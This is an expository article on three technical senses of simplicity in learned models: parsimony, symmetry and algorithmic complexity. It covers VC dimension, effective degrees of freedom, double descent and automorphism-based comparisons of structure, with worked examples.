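# Parsimony, symmetry and algorithmic complexity as measures of how simple a learned model is

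## What can be called simple in a learned model

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from fitting data. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights. A straight line fitted to measurements is a learned model with two parameters, and a large language model has billions. Scientists and engineers often prefer simple models, partly in the hope that they predict better and partly because people can follow them. "Simple" has at least three technical meanings. Parsimony means having few parts or little flexibility, symmetry means staying unchanged under many transformations, and low algorithmic complexity means having a short complete description.

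Parsimony, symmetry and algorithmic complexity often give different results for the same model. An engineer who calls a network simple may mean that it has few weights, that it gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, or that its weights compress into a small file. To conclude anything from the claim, a reader has to know what the engineer measured and what the measurement is for.

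### Four objects to measure

Four things can be simple in a learned model: the model class, meaning the set of all functions that a given form of model can express as its parameters vary; the individual function in that class that training produced; the parameter values that encode that function; and the explanation that a person gives of the model.

Take the line y = 2x + 1. A straight-line model stores it as a slope and an intercept. Now build a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, adds a bias (one more adjustable number), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units pass on, plus a final bias. Give 500 units an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.004, give the other 500 an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of −0.004, set every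 hidden bias to zero and the final bias to 1. Then

$$500(0.004)\max(0,x)\;-\;500(0.004)\max(0,-x)\;+\;1 \;=\; 2x+1$$

for every x. The network has 3,001 parameters and computes exactly the same line.

| Object | Straight-line model | 1,000-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Can pass through any 2 points with different x-values, but not any 3 | Can pass through any 1,001 such points |
| Function | y = 2x + 1 | y = 2x + 1 |
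| Parameter values | 2 numbers; no other pair gives this line | 3,001 numbers; infinitely many other settings give this line |
| Explanation | "Start at 1 and add 2 for each unit of input" | The same sentence for the outputs; a longer account for the internal steps |

The first row is a difference in capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes capacity as how flexibly a class can fit any training sample. For yes/no classification, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

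A class of functions can have low capacity even if its members are complicated. A class containing only two functions, each a zigzag with a thousand bends, can fit almost nothing, so its capacity is tiny, though both functions are complicated by any ordinary standard. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a class made up only of simple functions does have low capacity, because on the usual measures there are fewer simple functions than complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces some of the confusion to "Occam's Razor", a famous paper by Blumer and colleagues that labelled each hypothesis with a string of bits. A smaller class needs only shorter labels, and readers have sometimes mistaken short labels for a sign that the hypotheses themselves are simple.

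In the second row the two models are identical, so any measure that depends only on the function must give them the same score. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring simplicity on the function, because quantities computed from the parameters, such as the size of the weights, can change when the function does not. In the network above, the squares of all the parameters add up to about 1,001. Dividing every incoming weight by 10 and multiplying every outgoing weight by 10 reduces that sum to 12.6 but leaves every output the same. The smaller weights are therefore no evidence that the rescaled network computes a simpler function.

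This freedom in the parameters is a kind of symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry as a transformation g of the parameters θ that leaves the output unchanged on all inputs, f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x). Examples include rescaling a unit's weights and swapping two hidden units. The straight-line model has no such symmetry, since changing the slope or the intercept changes the line. The larger network is therefore far more symmetric in its parameters, but this reflects redundancy in the encoding, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes as many weight configurations representing one function. It is not evidence that the function itself is symmetric. Some of this redundancy can be removed, since two units with outgoing weights of 2 and −2 are enough to compute the same function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023)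 classes a network as losslessly compressible when a network with fewer units computes the same function.

The explanation is the object people most easily mistake for the model. "Start at 1 and add 2 for each unit of input" fully describes what the network outputs but leaves out the two groups of units and the cancellation between them, which are needed to explain how the network arrives at its answer. A short explanation can also be wrong. The same sentence would misdescribe a network that follows the line up to x = 50 and then bends. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, treats parsimony as a property of the explanation and only a proxy for understanding, which only tests with people can establish.

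*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) likewise distinguishes the complexity of a model's representation from the complexity of its interpretation. The paper aligns the two by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to representations its authors expect people to be able to interpret, such as sparse ones, which have few active elements. This expectation, "explanatory optimism", is a conjecture, and none of the paper's formal results assume it.

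### Prediction and understanding

People want simple models for two kinds of purpose. One is generalisation, which is performance on new data. For classification, statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from samples works, makes this exact. Let D be the unknown distribution that both the training examples and the new examples come from, each drawn independently, and let S be the training sample. For a learned function h,

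$$L_D(h)=\text{probability that } h \text{ mislabels a new example},\qquad L_S(h)=\text{fraction of } S \text{ that } h \text{ mislabels}.$$

The generalisation gap, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|, is the difference between a model's error on new data and its training error. A small gap means that the training error is a good estimate of the error on new data, but both errors can still be large. For example, a classifier that gets 40% of cases wrong in training and 40% wrong on new data has no gap.

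Capacity matters because of a theorem about the gap between training error and true error. A class has finite capacity if and only if, whatever the distribution D, a large enough sample will, with high probability, bring the two close together for every function in the class. The guarantee is stronger for classes with smaller capacity. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls the reasoning built on this result the theory's "core argument" for simplicity, and stresses that the simplicity in question belongs to classes and not to individual hypotheses. The argument is about how far a person can trust a training score and does not require the world to be simple.

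Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for properties of an individual function or its weights. They object that explanations of why deep networks generalise often treat the classical result, which justifies a preference for simple classes, as if it also justified a preference for small weights or short descriptions. Such properties may still predict generalisation, but the case for them has to come from experiments or further assumptions. A model from a high-capacity class can also generalise well. Ten data points give almost no guarantee about a class that can fit 1,001 points exactly, but training might still find the line.

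The other purpose is understanding. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish intrinsic interpretability, how well people can follow what the model itself does, from external interpretability, how much people can learn from the model about the part of the world it describes. In a demonstration they cite, the relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age printed on its box was positive, negative or absent depending on whether the model also included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A regression of price on age alone is easy to follow but can mislead. Adding the other variables makes the model harder to follow, but it may be the only way to learn something true about LEGO prices.

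Physicists make almost the same distinction in different terms. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for the transparency of a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge. One of their examples is the formula for how density falls off inside a halo of dark matter. Its form is plain and its few parameters have visible effects on the curve, but nobody can say why halos have that density profile. They also compare interpretability to description length, which links one of the purposes to one of the measures. Whether people understand models with shorter descriptions better is an empirical question. A remark by Poincaré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, is a reason for caution: "everyone calls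 simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits."

### Where the three notions come from

Parsimony is the oldest of the three measures. William of Ockham wrote in the fourteenth century that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", and Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, traces the idea to Aristotle's principle that nature does nothing in vain. John Punch wrote the better-known version, that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity, in 1639. Philosophers now distinguish two kinds of simplicity that such maxims conflate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses "parsimony" for positing few kinds of thing and "elegance" for having few or concise basic principles. Increasing one typically reduces the other. For example, astronomers who posited Neptune before anyone could observe it added a planet, but they could then explain the disturbed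 orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

The philosophers' terms do not transfer directly to machine learning. The encyclopedia's notes count the removal of epicycles and free parameters, from Ptolemy to Copernicus to Kepler, as a gain in elegance, not parsimony. A statistician would call a model with fewer free parameters more parsimonious, and Dubova and colleagues use "parsimony" both for having few meaningful components and for being able to fit few patterns of data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* draws a distinction that matters more in practice, between cutting posits that do no explanatory work and preferring fewer posits even when all of them do some. Merging the 1,000 units into two removes posits that do no explanatory work, and hardly anyone would object to it. Preferring a two-unit network to a 1,000-unit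 network that computes a different function is a much stronger policy and needs its own justification.

Symmetry, in its technical sense, means invariance under a specified group of transformations. A square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. The concept took on its modern role through physics. Galileo argued that no experiment inside a ship's closed cabin could show whether the ship was at rest or moving smoothly, a prediction that doesn't require knowing the detailed laws behind the experiments. For a long time, physicists derived such invariances from laws they already had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity reversed the order, and Eugene Wigner later described it as natural to derive the laws of nature from invariance and test them against it. An assumed symmetry simplifies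 by ruling out every law that breaks it.

A related idea is that an object with more structure has fewer symmetries. If the natural numbers are treated as a bare collection, with no order or arithmetic, every reshuffling of them is a symmetry. If the number 0 is singled out, only the reshufflings that keep 0 in place are symmetries. *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure* (Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall, 2022) examines attempts to turn this idea into a criterion and concludes that an object's symmetries alone cannot settle every comparison.

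Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed algorithmic complexity in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol in a series, assuming only that some computable process generates the series. Kolmogorov complexity, as the measure is now called, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, in a chosen programming language. Unlike capacity, it applies to a single object. The 3,001 parameters above have a short program because they consist of a few values repeated hundreds of times. Irregular weights can compute the same line, provided that within each group of 500 the products of incoming and outgoing weights add up to 2. Listing those 2,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 64,000 bits, while a program for the line itself stays as short as before. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes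 the weights or the function.

### From a claim to a test

Suppose, then, that someone calls a network simple because 90% of its weights are zero. Checking the claim takes four steps, in this order.

1. Name the object. Here it is the parameter values. The function might be intricate, and the class from which it came has whatever capacity it had before.
2. Choose a measure that fits the object. A count of non-zero weights is one, and it needs a convention for weights that are merely close to zero.
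3. Take the measurement and record the conditions. Dubova and colleagues note that the result can depend on whether one measures before or after fitting, and that some measures, such as the effective number of parameters, depend on the data as well as on the model.
4. Test the number against the purpose. For prediction, that means checking across many trained networks whether fewer non-zero weights go with a smaller generalisation gap. For intrinsic interpretability, it means checking whether people given the sparser network can better say what it will do. For external interpretability, the comparison has to be with the world.

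## Counting parts and flexibility: parsimony

Dubova and colleagues separate two senses of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or rules, and parsimonious by constraints if it can fit few patterns of data. Chomsky's universal grammar is parsimonious by components because it posits a small set of rules behind every human language, whereas a rival account might posit separate rules for each. A model of an untested drug that allows only one outcome, no effect, is parsimonious by constraints, and almost any trial could contradict it. A model that allows an effect of any size, in either direction, is less parsimonious in this sense because it fits whatever the trial finds.

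The two forms of parsimony coincide when the parts are adjustable. Each variable added to a regression brings a coefficient, which lets the regression match data that it could not match before. The two forms also coincide when scientists are unsure about the parts. Climate models contain many hypotheses on which climate scientists disagree, so a given climate model is compatible with many outcomes. The two forms diverge when the parts are numerous but fixed. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, is complex by components because it has many theoretical parts, but it is parsimonious by constraints because it makes extremely precise predictions.

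Dubova and colleagues observe that work on predictive accuracy mostly concerns constraints, while work on interpretability often concerns components, though both use the same word. An argument for one form of parsimony therefore doesn't automatically support the other.

Parsimony by constraints has an exact version in information theory. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* interprets a model's complexity as the logarithm of the number of its probability distributions that can be distinguished using the data. Suppose a model allows two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The coins are hard to tell apart after one toss, and the complexity is log₂(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.14 bits. As the number of tosses grows, the complexity approaches log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The model's flexibility therefore depends partly on how much data there is.

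### From raw counts to effective parameters

The easiest way to measure parsimony is to count the parameters, which requires only the form of the model and no data. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper about models in cognitive neuroscience, objects that the count misses differences that seem important. A linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of parameters score the same, although the nonlinear one can often express more. A model that puts weight on a few features also scores the same as one that puts weight on 500, if both started from the same list of features.

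Counting only the parts in use deals with the second objection. These parts are the non-zero coefficients or input variables in a linear model, the rules in a rule list, and the nodes or leaves in a decision tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets and used such counts as stand-ins for interpretability. They did not rank different kinds of model by interpretability because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare them. A regression with eight non-zero coefficients and a tree with eight leaves have the same count, but this is very weak evidence that they are equally interpretable. The methods that explicitly optimised for sparsity also took significantly longer to train.

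To choose between models, a statistician also has to decide how much better fit an extra parameter must buy. The two best-known answers are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L.$$

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, meaning the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 data points, AIC adds 2 to the score for each parameter and BIC adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In a regression with normally distributed errors, an extra variable lowers the AIC if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than about 0.2%, and lowers the BIC if it cuts the sum by more than about 0.7%. A variable that cuts it by 0.4% therefore lowers the AIC but raises the BIC. The two criteria count the same parameters but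 penalize them differently because AIC estimates how well the model will predict, while BIC approximates how probable the model is given the data.

Models fitted to small samples need a larger penalty for their parameters. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010) uses a corrected AIC penalty of 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for k parameters and n data points. For ten parameters, the penalty is 20.2 with 1,000 data points and 31.6 with 30.

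Both criteria need a value for k, and the raw count can be too high. Ridge regression is the standard illustration. It chooses coefficients by minimising the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. Its effective number of parameters, or effective degrees of freedom, is

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

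where the d_j are the singular values of the table of inputs. Each one measures how much the inputs vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Take two parameters, squared singular values of 10 and 0.1, and λ = 1. Then

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{10}{11}+\frac{0.1}{1.1}\approx 0.909+0.091=1.$$

The inputs vary a lot along the first direction, and the coefficient there keeps 91% of the value it would have without the penalty. The coefficient along the second direction keeps only 9%. These fractions add up to 1, so the two parameters together count as one. With λ = 0, they count as two.

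The formula is a case of a more general definition. In the form given by Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, it is

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i),$$

with σ² the variance of the noise, y_i an observed outcome and ŷ_i the model's fitted value for it. If random noise in an observation drags the fitted value along with it, the covariance is high and the model is flexible. The number also has a practical meaning. Imagine collecting fresh outcomes at exactly the same inputs. On average, the squared error on them exceeds the training error by 2σ²df/n. Multiply that by n/σ² and the charge is 2 per degree of freedom, the same as in AIC. This is why a statistician can put the effective number in place of k.

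The definition also includes flexibility that counting the finished model's parts leaves out. Suppose an analyst has 50 uncorrelated variables, all unrelated to the outcome, and keeps only the one that fits best. The finished regression has one variable and one slope, but it has about 6.5 degrees of freedom because the analyst has in effect searched for the variable that best fits the noise.

Bayesian statisticians count effective parameters by how much the data narrow down each one. *Measuring the effective complexity of cosmological models* tested one such count on polynomials. When there were too few data, the count stopped rising at four, however many parameters the polynomial had. Parameters that the data barely constrain are common in science. *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, by Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, describes "sloppy" models in physics, biology, economics and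 engineering, in which many combinations of parameters can change by factors of ten or more with little effect on the predictions.

### Any dataset in one parameter

Raw parameter counts can also be far too low. The family of curves sin(ax) has infinite VC dimension even though its only parameter is a. Sterkenburg and colleagues give this example in arguing that a parameter count depends on how one chooses to write a model down.

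Turn the curve into a yes/no classifier by answering "yes" wherever sin(ax) is positive. Place the points to be classified at x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To produce any desired pattern of answers, start from 1, add 2 if the first point should get a "no", add 4 if the second should, add 8 if the third should, and so on, then multiply the total by π. For the pattern no, yes, no the total is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11, so a = 11π, and

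$$\sin\tfrac{11\pi}{2}=-1,\qquad \sin\tfrac{11\pi}{4}\approx 0.71,\qquad \sin\tfrac{11\pi}{8}\approx -0.92.$$

The recipe works for any number of points, so there is no largest set that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have more parameters but a VC dimension of only 3.

Steven Piantadosi published a one-parameter formula in 2018 that can fit any scatter plot. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, extended the idea to sounds and images and explained how it works. The method scales the data to lie between 0 and 1, writes each value in binary, here to eight bits, and joins the strings end to end into a single binary fraction, α. The first eight bits of α give the first value. Multiplying α by 256 and dropping the whole-number part moves the next value's bits to the front, and repeating this step recovers each later value in turn.

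With the values 0.75, 0.125 and 0.6875, the joined string is 110000000010000010110000, and α is about 0.750499.

| Value | Eight bits | Recovering it from α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11000000 | α ≈ 0.7505 |
| 0.125 | 00100000 | 256 × α ≈ 192.1277, which leaves 0.1277 |
| 0.6875 | 10110000 | 256 × 256 × α = 49,184.6875, which leaves 0.6875 |

Every recovered value lies within 1/256 of the original, and more bits per value would bring it closer. Boué then gives a smooth formula that does the same job,

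$$f_\alpha(x)=\sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where τ is a fixed constant that sets the precision and x is the position of a value in the list. By changing α alone, he made it draw animals, reproduce a voice saying "Hello world" and generate small colour images of 3,072 numbers each.

At eight bits per value, storing 1,000 data points takes 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits of α. The formula stores the data without compressing it or learning anything from it, so Boué does not expect it to generalise, and his test on a time series confirms this.

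A real computer stores numbers at finite precision, so it cannot fully exploit such formulas. If it stores a in 32 bits, sin(ax) can be at most 2³² different functions. Labelling m points in every possible way takes 2ᵐ functions, so the VC dimension is at most 32. At a fixed precision, the number of parameters therefore limits capacity. For large networks the limit is too high to be informative, since a billion parameters at 16 bits each allow a VC dimension of up to 16 billion. The formulas also show that parsimony by components can imply very little about constraints, because each has a single adjustable part and can fit anything.

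### Double descent

Statisticians long expected error on new data to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows more flexible, first falling as the model picks up real patterns and then rising as it picks up noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that error can fall again after the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. They named this double descent. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. Degree 1 is too rigid and degree 20 swings wildly, but degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well.

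One response is that simplicity no longer matters for prediction, and another is that the number of parameters was the wrong quantity to plot. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) defends the second response for three methods outside deep learning by reanalyzing Belkin's experiments.

The decision trees are the clearest case. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples. Belkin's group added parameters beyond that limit by averaging several fully grown trees, so their horizontal axis combined two ways of enlarging a model. Curth and colleagues varied them separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave an error curve that was U-shaped or fell and levelled off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the error. The peak occurred exactly where Belkin's group had switched from adding leaves to adding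 trees, and Curth and colleagues could move it or remove it by switching earlier. They found the same pattern in boosting, a method that trains small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

Linear regression took more work, because adding features seems to be the only way to add parameters to it. But when the features outnumber the n data points, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the usual procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Curth and colleagues proved that this solution makes the same predictions as ordinary regression on just n new features, which the procedure builds from all the original ones without using the outcomes. Once there are more than n features, adding others improves the n new ones, while the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. By alternating between the two mechanisms,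 the researchers produced error curves with several peaks. Their ability to control where the peaks appear is strong evidence that they identified the cause.

They also wanted a single scale on which to compare such models. All three methods are smoothers, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If s_i(x) is the weight on example i when the model predicts at input x, the effective number of parameters over m inputs is

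$$p=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2.$$

A model that averages the k nearest of n training examples gives each of those k a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is p = n/k. With 10,000 examples, p is 10,000 if the model copies the nearest neighbour and 100 if it averages 100 neighbours. For ordinary regression with fewer coefficients than data points, p at the training inputs equals the number of coefficients.

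The value of p depends heavily on which inputs go into the formula. At each training input, a regression that fits the training data perfectly puts all its weight on that input's own example, so p stays at n however many features are added. At new inputs, the same regression spreads its weight over many examples, and p falls as features are added past the threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against p at new inputs, the curve was U-shaped for all three methods, with no separate second descent.

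The formula is weak for trees because it treats the weights as given, while a tree-growing algorithm uses the outcomes to choose its splits. A tree with two leaves scores two at its training inputs whether the algorithm considered one variable or a thousand, much as the regression chosen from 50 variables appears to have a single slope. The formula also gives different results from the ridge formula except in ordinary regression. In the example with squared singular values of 10 and 0.1, it gives 0.83 at the training inputs, while the ridge formula gives 1.

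### Effective counts for neural networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep learning, a limit that Sterkenburg and colleagues also note. A neural network's output is not generally a weighted sum of its training labels, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) showed how to approximate it as one in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. Each small training step changes the output almost linearly, and under squared error that change is a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that depends on the current predictions. Adding up the steps gives a set of weights for the trained network.

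They then trained networks with one hidden layer, of increasing width, to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. The error on new photographs showed double descent. The effective number of parameters at the training inputs rose with width, but the number at new inputs fell once the network was past the interpolation threshold. This suggests that a wider network can behave more simply on new photographs even as it fits its training photographs more tightly.

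Jeffares and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network's performance on new data improves long after it has fitted the training data. One earlier explanation was that the weights shrink late in training, but in another example they grow. The researchers reproduced both examples. In each, the gap between the two effective counts widened as performance on new data improved, whereas the size of the weights did not change in a consistent direction. For one example, they had to lower the learning rate to keep the approximation accurate, which made the grokking less pronounced.

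The approximation holds only when each training step is small. It also requires computing how every training and test prediction depends on the parameters at every step, which the researchers think would probably take too much computation for extremely large networks. However, the explanation may be less needed for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers (a kind of image model) improve with size. This may be due to common training practices such as early stopping, which halts training before the fit is perfect.

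*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains double descent with another effective count, effective dimensionality. This is the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine, judged by how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Effective dimensionality rises as a network grows towards the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold, there are more solutions around which the error is flat in many directions, so training is more likely to find one of them, and effective dimensionality falls. The learning coefficient, a later measure, is also based on the shape of the error around a solution.

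Curth and colleagues had already objected to an earlier count of this kind. In linear regression, the count does not fall once the parameters outnumber the data, so it cannot explain double descent there. Two ways of counting effective parameters can therefore agree about neural networks but disagree about a much simpler method. A claim that a network "uses few effective parameters" is incomplete without the formula used to count them.

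Patil and colleagues tried to extend degrees of freedom beyond smoothers. They define a model's degrees of freedom as the number of features an ordinary regression would need to show the same generalisation gap, a definition that works for any kind of prediction model. In one example they fitted regressions with between 1 and 300 features to 100 data points. The classical count rose to 100 and stayed there, as it must for any model that fits its training data perfectly. One version of the new count fell again beyond 100 features. The model with the lowest error on new data had more than 100 features but was fairly low on this new count.

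Patil and colleagues calculate degrees of freedom from an estimate of prediction error, which limits the number's value for forecasting performance. In the version that covers every source of the gap between training and prediction error, a low score partly reflects the model's good performance on new data, so it is not independent evidence that the model will perform well. The count used by Curth and colleagues needs new inputs but not their correct labels, which makes it the better candidate for prediction. They used it with some success to choose among boosting models that all had zero training error, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

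### What to report with a count

Anyone who counts a model's components has to say what a component is. The curve y = a + bx + cx² has one input variable, two features and three parameters. It is nonlinear in x but linear in the features x and x², so *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines "linear" relative to a fixed set of features. Dubova and colleagues raise the same difficulty for causal models, where an analyst could count nodes, root causes or variables, and could describe the parts at several levels of abstraction.

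The time of the count matters just as much. For the regression chosen from 50 unrelated variables, three defensible answers are far apart.

| What the analyst counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidate variables, before fitting | 50 |
| Variables in the finished model | 1 |
| Degrees of freedom, including the search | About 6.5 |

The figure of 1 is right for someone who has to read the finished model, but 6.5 is much more accurate for judging how far to trust its training error.

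Finally, the count may describe a class of models or a particular model. Ordinary regression and heavily penalised ridge regression use the same class of linear functions, so the VC dimension and similar measures of the class are the same for both. Their degrees of freedom differ because these also depend on the fitting method. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines a measure for a training procedure: the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit, on average, with almost no training error. Longer training can raise that number without adding parameters. A finished model with every parameter fixed has no flexibility left, so a claim that it is parsimonious by constraints has to be about the class it came from or the procedure that produced it.

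## Finding a model's symmetries

To measure a model's symmetry, an analyst has to decide which transformations to try, just as counting its parts requires deciding what a part is. The analyst then tests which transformations leave the model unchanged. The more that do, the simpler the model is in this sense, because more symmetry means less structure.

### Why more symmetry means less structure

The automorphism group of an object X, written Aut(X), is the set of all transformations of X onto itself that preserve its structure. For example, the four corners of a square, treated only as a set of points, have 24 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging them. If the sides are included, neighbouring corners must stay neighbours, and only 8 symmetries remain: four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections. If one corner is also painted red, only 2 remain, the rotation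 that moves nothing and the reflection across the diagonal through the red corner. Each addition is more structure to preserve, so fewer transformations qualify.

Philosophers of physics use this idea to compare theories. Barrett and Manchak, in *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us About Structure?*, give the example of Newtonian spacetime, which distinguishes objects at rest from objects moving at a constant velocity, and Galilean spacetime, which does not. Adding the same constant velocity to everything is a symmetry of Galilean spacetime but not of Newtonian spacetime, which therefore has more structure. If two theories make the same predictions, many philosophers prefer the one that attributes less structure to the world.

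The comparison needs an exact rule. The standard one is SYM*:

$$X \text{ has at least as much structure as } Y \text{ if and only if } \mathrm{Aut}(X)\subseteq \mathrm{Aut}(Y).$$

The painted square's two symmetries are among the plain square's eight, which are among the 24 of the bare points, so SYM* orders the three objects correctly.

Checking whether one object's automorphisms include the other's fails when the objects consist of different points. A square with corners A, B, C and D has the same structure as one with corners E, F, G and H, but no shuffle of the first four letters is a shuffle of the last four, so neither group contains the other. Wilhelm (2021), in *Comparing the Structures of Mathematical Objects*, argued that the mistake was to compare automorphisms as sets rather than as groups. His criterion, Subgroup, requires only that Aut(X) be isomorphic to a subgroup of Aut(Y),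 meaning that Aut(Y) contains transformations that combine with one another in the same pattern as those of X. The two squares tie under this criterion.

Barrett and colleagues replied that Subgroup gives the wrong answer in clear cases. Singling out 0 in the natural numbers, as in the earlier example, adds structure. But the shuffles that keep 0 in place are the shuffles of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and these combine in the same pattern as the shuffles of the whole collection, so the two objects have equal structure under Subgroup. A second case is the numbers 0 to 4 with addition modulo 5. They have four symmetries (multiplying every number by 1, 2, 3 or 4), and two of these form a group with the same pattern as the symmetries of a bare pair of points. Under Subgroup, the bare pair therefore has at least as much structure as the five numbers with their addition.

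Barrett and colleagues base their diagnosis on implicit definability. An object implicitly defines a feature if all its automorphisms leave the feature in place. A square implicitly defines which of its corners are opposite each other, because every rotation and reflection takes opposite corners to opposite corners. It does not implicitly define its top-left corner, because a quarter turn moves that corner. Barrett and colleagues point out that Aut(X) is contained in Aut(Y) exactly when X implicitly defines every basic structure of Y. So where SYM* applies, it tests whether X already has all the structure that Y has. Subgroup has no such connection to implicit definability, because it discards information about which points each transformation moves.

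They propose a criterion, SYM+, that keeps this information and still allows different points. It starts from a function f that matches each point of Y to a different point of X. Relative to f, X has at least as much structure as Y if there is a homomorphism F from Aut(X) to Aut(Y), meaning a map that respects how transformations combine, such that

$$s(f(y)) = f\big(F(s)(y)\big)$$

for every automorphism s of X and every point y of Y. Every symmetry of X has to move the matched points as some symmetry of Y moves the originals. The two squares tie if f matches their corners in order around the edge, but not if it exchanges two neighbouring corners. A comparison by SYM+ is therefore only as good as the matching. SYM+ also never finds that X has as much structure as a Y with more points, because no such matching exists.

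None of the three criteria works for an object whose only symmetry is the identity, the transformation that moves nothing. The identity is a symmetry of every object, so under SYM* such an object has at least as much structure as any other object on the same points. Wilhelm was willing to accept that its structure is "maxed out". Barrett and colleagues call the problem triviality and give a counterexample, an L-shaped piece of flat spacetime that simplifies David Malament's example with a giraffe-shaped hole. Its irregular outline rules out every symmetry except the identity, but specifying an orientation, which distinguishes left-handed from right-handed, still adds structure without changing the automorphism group.

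Comparing small regions would help with the L-shape, whose interior is as uniform as any flat spacetime, but not with every spacetime. Barrett and Manchak use "Heraclitus" spacetimes, in which no two regions match, however small. Adding an independent field to one of these increases its structure without changing even its local symmetries. Barrett and colleagues conclude that implicit definability is the right idea but that different comparisons need different criteria.

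### Symmetries of the function

For a learned function f, the points are the possible inputs, and a symmetry is a transformation g with f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. Two models that take the same inputs are defined on the same points, so SYM* can compare them without a matching. SYM* gives only a partial ranking, because a function that is unchanged when its inputs are reversed and one that is unchanged when they are shifted cyclically may each lack the other's symmetry. The argument from implicit definability does not justify ranking such functions by their number of symmetries.

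The analyst also has to decide in advance which transformations are eligible. For example, a rule might answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. If every reshuffling of those inputs is eligible, any rule that answers yes to exactly eight of them has 8! × 120! symmetries, however intricate it is. If only reorderings of the seven bits are eligible, there are 5,040 candidates, and how many of them are symmetries depends on the rule.

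A practical problem with counting exact symmetries is that a few exceptions can leave a model with only the trivial one, the identity. Majority vote, which answers yes if at least four of the seven bits are 1, gives the same answer under all 5,040 reorderings of the bits. If its answer is reversed on just six inputs, 1000000, 1100000 and so on up to 1111110, each becomes the only exception among the inputs with the same number of ones. A symmetry must then leave all six unchanged, and only the identity does. Yet randomly reordering a random input still leaves the answer the same about 91% of the time. An exact count of symmetries therefore gives this rule the same result as one with no pattern at all.

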